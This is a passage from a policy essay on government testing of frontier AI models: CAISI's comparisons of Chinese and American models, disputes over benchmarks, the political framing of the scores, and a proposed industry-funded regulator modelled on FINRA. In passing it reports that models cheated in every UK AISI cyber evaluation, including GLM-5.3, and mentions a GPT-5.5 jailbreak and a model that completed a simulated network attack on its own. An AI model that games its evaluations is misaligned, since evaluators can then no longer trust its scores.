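The most detailed criticism of CAISI's methods concerns its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three tests account for the large gap in overall scores. The published results support this claim. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek's model by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three tests and by no more than 7 on the other six.

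| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% | CAISI ran only some of the tasks on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 44% | The test is private, so outsiders cannot repeat it |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | CAISI did not use the public leaderboard's scoring method |

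A gap that comes from three tests can still be real. On five of the other six, either at least one of the two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's, scored above 90% or their scores were within five points of each other, so those tests could reveal little difference. Hard tests separate strong models better than easy ones do. Keeping PortBench private also prevents developers from training on it.

CAISI doesn't seem to have replied to Brand and Lambert directly, but it had already answered some of their points in its report. CAISI said it had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it disclosed the estimated score and the different scoring method. It also promised to explain more fully how it combines tests. Outsiders would need that explanation to check how much each test contributes.

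CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 avoided two of the three problems. It left out ARC-AGI-2 and gave GLM-5.2 a measured score on the hacking puzzles. These changes make the two reports harder to compare. The Chinese lag went from about eight months to about six, and some of that difference may come from the new set of tests. CAISI could solve this by scoring every model on both the old and new sets for a while.

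Brand and Lambert's other complaint, about how CAISI tests coding, is harder to settle. CAISI uses a simple set-up that lets the model run commands in a loop, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Better tools would probably raise every model's score, but nobody knows which scores would rise most. Brand and Lambert themselves disagree about how close open models are to the frontier, with Brand placing them closer.

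The disagreement is about the size of the American lead. Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI that has shown a gap of about three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1, though they consider it incomplete because it also relies on simple set-ups. According to Transformer, DeepSeek said when it launched V4 that the model was three to six months behind. A Chinese company has little reason to claim falsely that it is behind, so its admission is better evidence that the lead exists than any American score.

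### Scores as a national contest

On 23 July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that CAISI's new report showed that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and he credited what he called the greatest innovators the world has ever seen. He was right about the ranking, but UK AISI and CAISI had called their findings preliminary and based the overall cyber score on one benchmark. They also reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself, which would matter far more to a hospital's security staff than which country's models rank higher.

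Some of the national framing comes from the testers. When CAISI announced its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, it said the company's models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Adoption measures commercial success and has no obvious place in a safety assessment. The evaluation's own data also complicated the adoption finding. TechRepublic reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by more than 1,000% since January, and that DeepSeek V3.1 drew about 25% more queries on OpenRouter in its first month than the American open-weight model in the comparison. American models as a whole could still have been far ahead, but a reader who saw only the headline would have missed this growth.

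CAISI has nevertheless published findings favorable to Chinese models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven tests. In July it reported that no public hijacking attack had worked on GLM-5.2. These findings are good evidence that officials don't simply suppress inconvenient results, though outsiders can't know what CAISI has left unpublished. CAISI would address that doubt by promising to report on every major release by a fixed date, whatever the result.

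CAISI's choice of questions can also favour one side. CAISI measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and it gives American models the same questions. But it doesn't appear to have published a matching test for the American government's narratives, which the Brazilian bank might also care about.

China has long objected to American and allied measures against its technology companies. When several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025, its foreign ministry accused them of stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology. Lutnick's posts make that accusation easier to believe, even when the scores behind them are accurate. They may also discourage cooperation. If Moonshot AI let CAISI test a model before release, it would have to expect a cabinet secretary to use the results to promote its American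 competitors.

CAISI's position in the government makes this hard to avoid. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and took Anthropic's Fable offline in June. Political leaders also choose its director. Transformer cites a Daily Signal report that the department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, for the job but changed its mind while he was preparing to start. The reason is not public, and his past work for those companies could also have raised doubts about his neutrality. Giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish its findings before any cabinet member comments on them would give the testers some independence from the department's other work.

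### What British involvement adds

Having a second institute test a model makes it harder for one government to skew the results. UK AISI has its own staff and tests, and no British company is competing with Moonshot for the lead in hacking ability. AISI has also published embarrassing findings about American models, including the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so GLM-5.3's cheating is probably not a problem specific to Chinese models.

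But UK AISI isn't neutral. It depends on American companies for early access, and China may see a joint report as the work of two allies. UK AISI's participation also couldn't make up for the thin evidence on Kimi K3, since both institutes faced the same hosting limits. The report also gives the American results as averages for the "most cyber-capable" models without naming those models in its text, which makes the comparison harder to check.

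Separate tests can be more convincing than joint ones. CAISI and UK AISI each found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, using different sets of tasks. An error in one set is unlikely to explain why the two results agree. If the institutes had worked together from the start, a single mistake could have affected both their findings.

Results from countries further from the contest would help more. Singapore and Kenya are founding members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which UK AISI also belongs. Singapore's institute could run the same tests on GLM-5.3 and a leading American model and publish both results. It would need the American developer's help to switch off that model's safeguards. Publishing the August framework would answer Conner's question about whether it lets companies share models with foreign governments at all.

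### A regulator paid for by the industry

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a different plan for testing. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models with the industry's participation. The body would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund. FINRA writes rules for those firms, inspects them and fines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

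The AI version would also answer to the SEC, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that summarised the Bloomberg story. Technology and financial companies would help set the safety standards. The tests, the funding details and the SEC's exact role were undecided. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan. Independent technical experts would review models under federal oversight, and companies would supply the money and computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his plan.

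Such a body could pay engineers more than the government does and have clearer rules than the August review. FINRA must normally file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Firms can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a court. Anthropic had no comparable process when the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign access to Fable. But as a private organisation, FINRA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a group like Protect Democracy couldn't use that law to demand its records. Congress would have to write a duty to publish into the new body's charter.

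The conflict of interest would be worse than in finance. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Perhaps half a dozen American companies build frontier models, and each would be paying for tests of itself and its closest rivals. They could favour standards that are easy to meet for a company with hundreds of safety staff but not for a small open-weight developer. It would help if independent members outnumbered industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA, and if fees didn't depend on test results.

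FINRA's history shows the danger of a narrow jurisdiction. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business they didn't oversee. An AI body that covered only its members' closed models could similarly miss a dangerous model that anyone can download.

Chinese models would be the hardest case. Few people outside the United States would believe a bad score for Kimi K3 from a body that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for. Brokers generally have to join FINRA to sell securities to the American public, and Congress could similarly require any company, foreign or domestic, that sells access to a frontier model in the United States to join the testing body. That would cover Alibaba's paid service, but not a downloaded copy of Qwen. A government institute or a foreign one should probably test the Chinese models instead.

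The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether such a body worked. Steele (2026) was more sceptical, drawing on financial regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* to argue in September that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing Bessent's plan in July, and there is no public sign that the administration has since adopted or dropped it. The companies' agreement on 3 December to hire external auditors is a looser form of self-regulation, with no FINRA-style body to set the auditors' standards.

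### Whether the exemption itself does harm

The August review's test of GPT-6 is just as accurate with Chinese models left out, and officials can still use it to find a dangerous ability and get it fixed. But they can't use the review to show that American models are safer than models it didn't cover. CAISI's public tests can support some comparisons, provided readers know which version of each model CAISI used.

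The exemption spares foreign models a test, so it also seems unlikely to convince foreigners that the review is biased against them. They have more reason to object to the extra search for backdoors in "adversary" systems and to Lutnick's use of the scores. American developers may find the exemption unfair and could reasonably ask officials to explain it, but they can still believe the test results.

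Secrecy does wider damage because it prevents people from judging the exemption. Outsiders can't tell whether closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max are exempt because of their nationality. They also can't tell whether officials left out open-weight models for security reasons or to help American industry. Publishing the framework would at least let the Brazilian bank see what the review covers, even if the exemption stayed. If officials dropped the exemption but kept the secrecy, Moonshot's models would face classified tests run by a rival government, and the bank would have little reason to believe a bad result.
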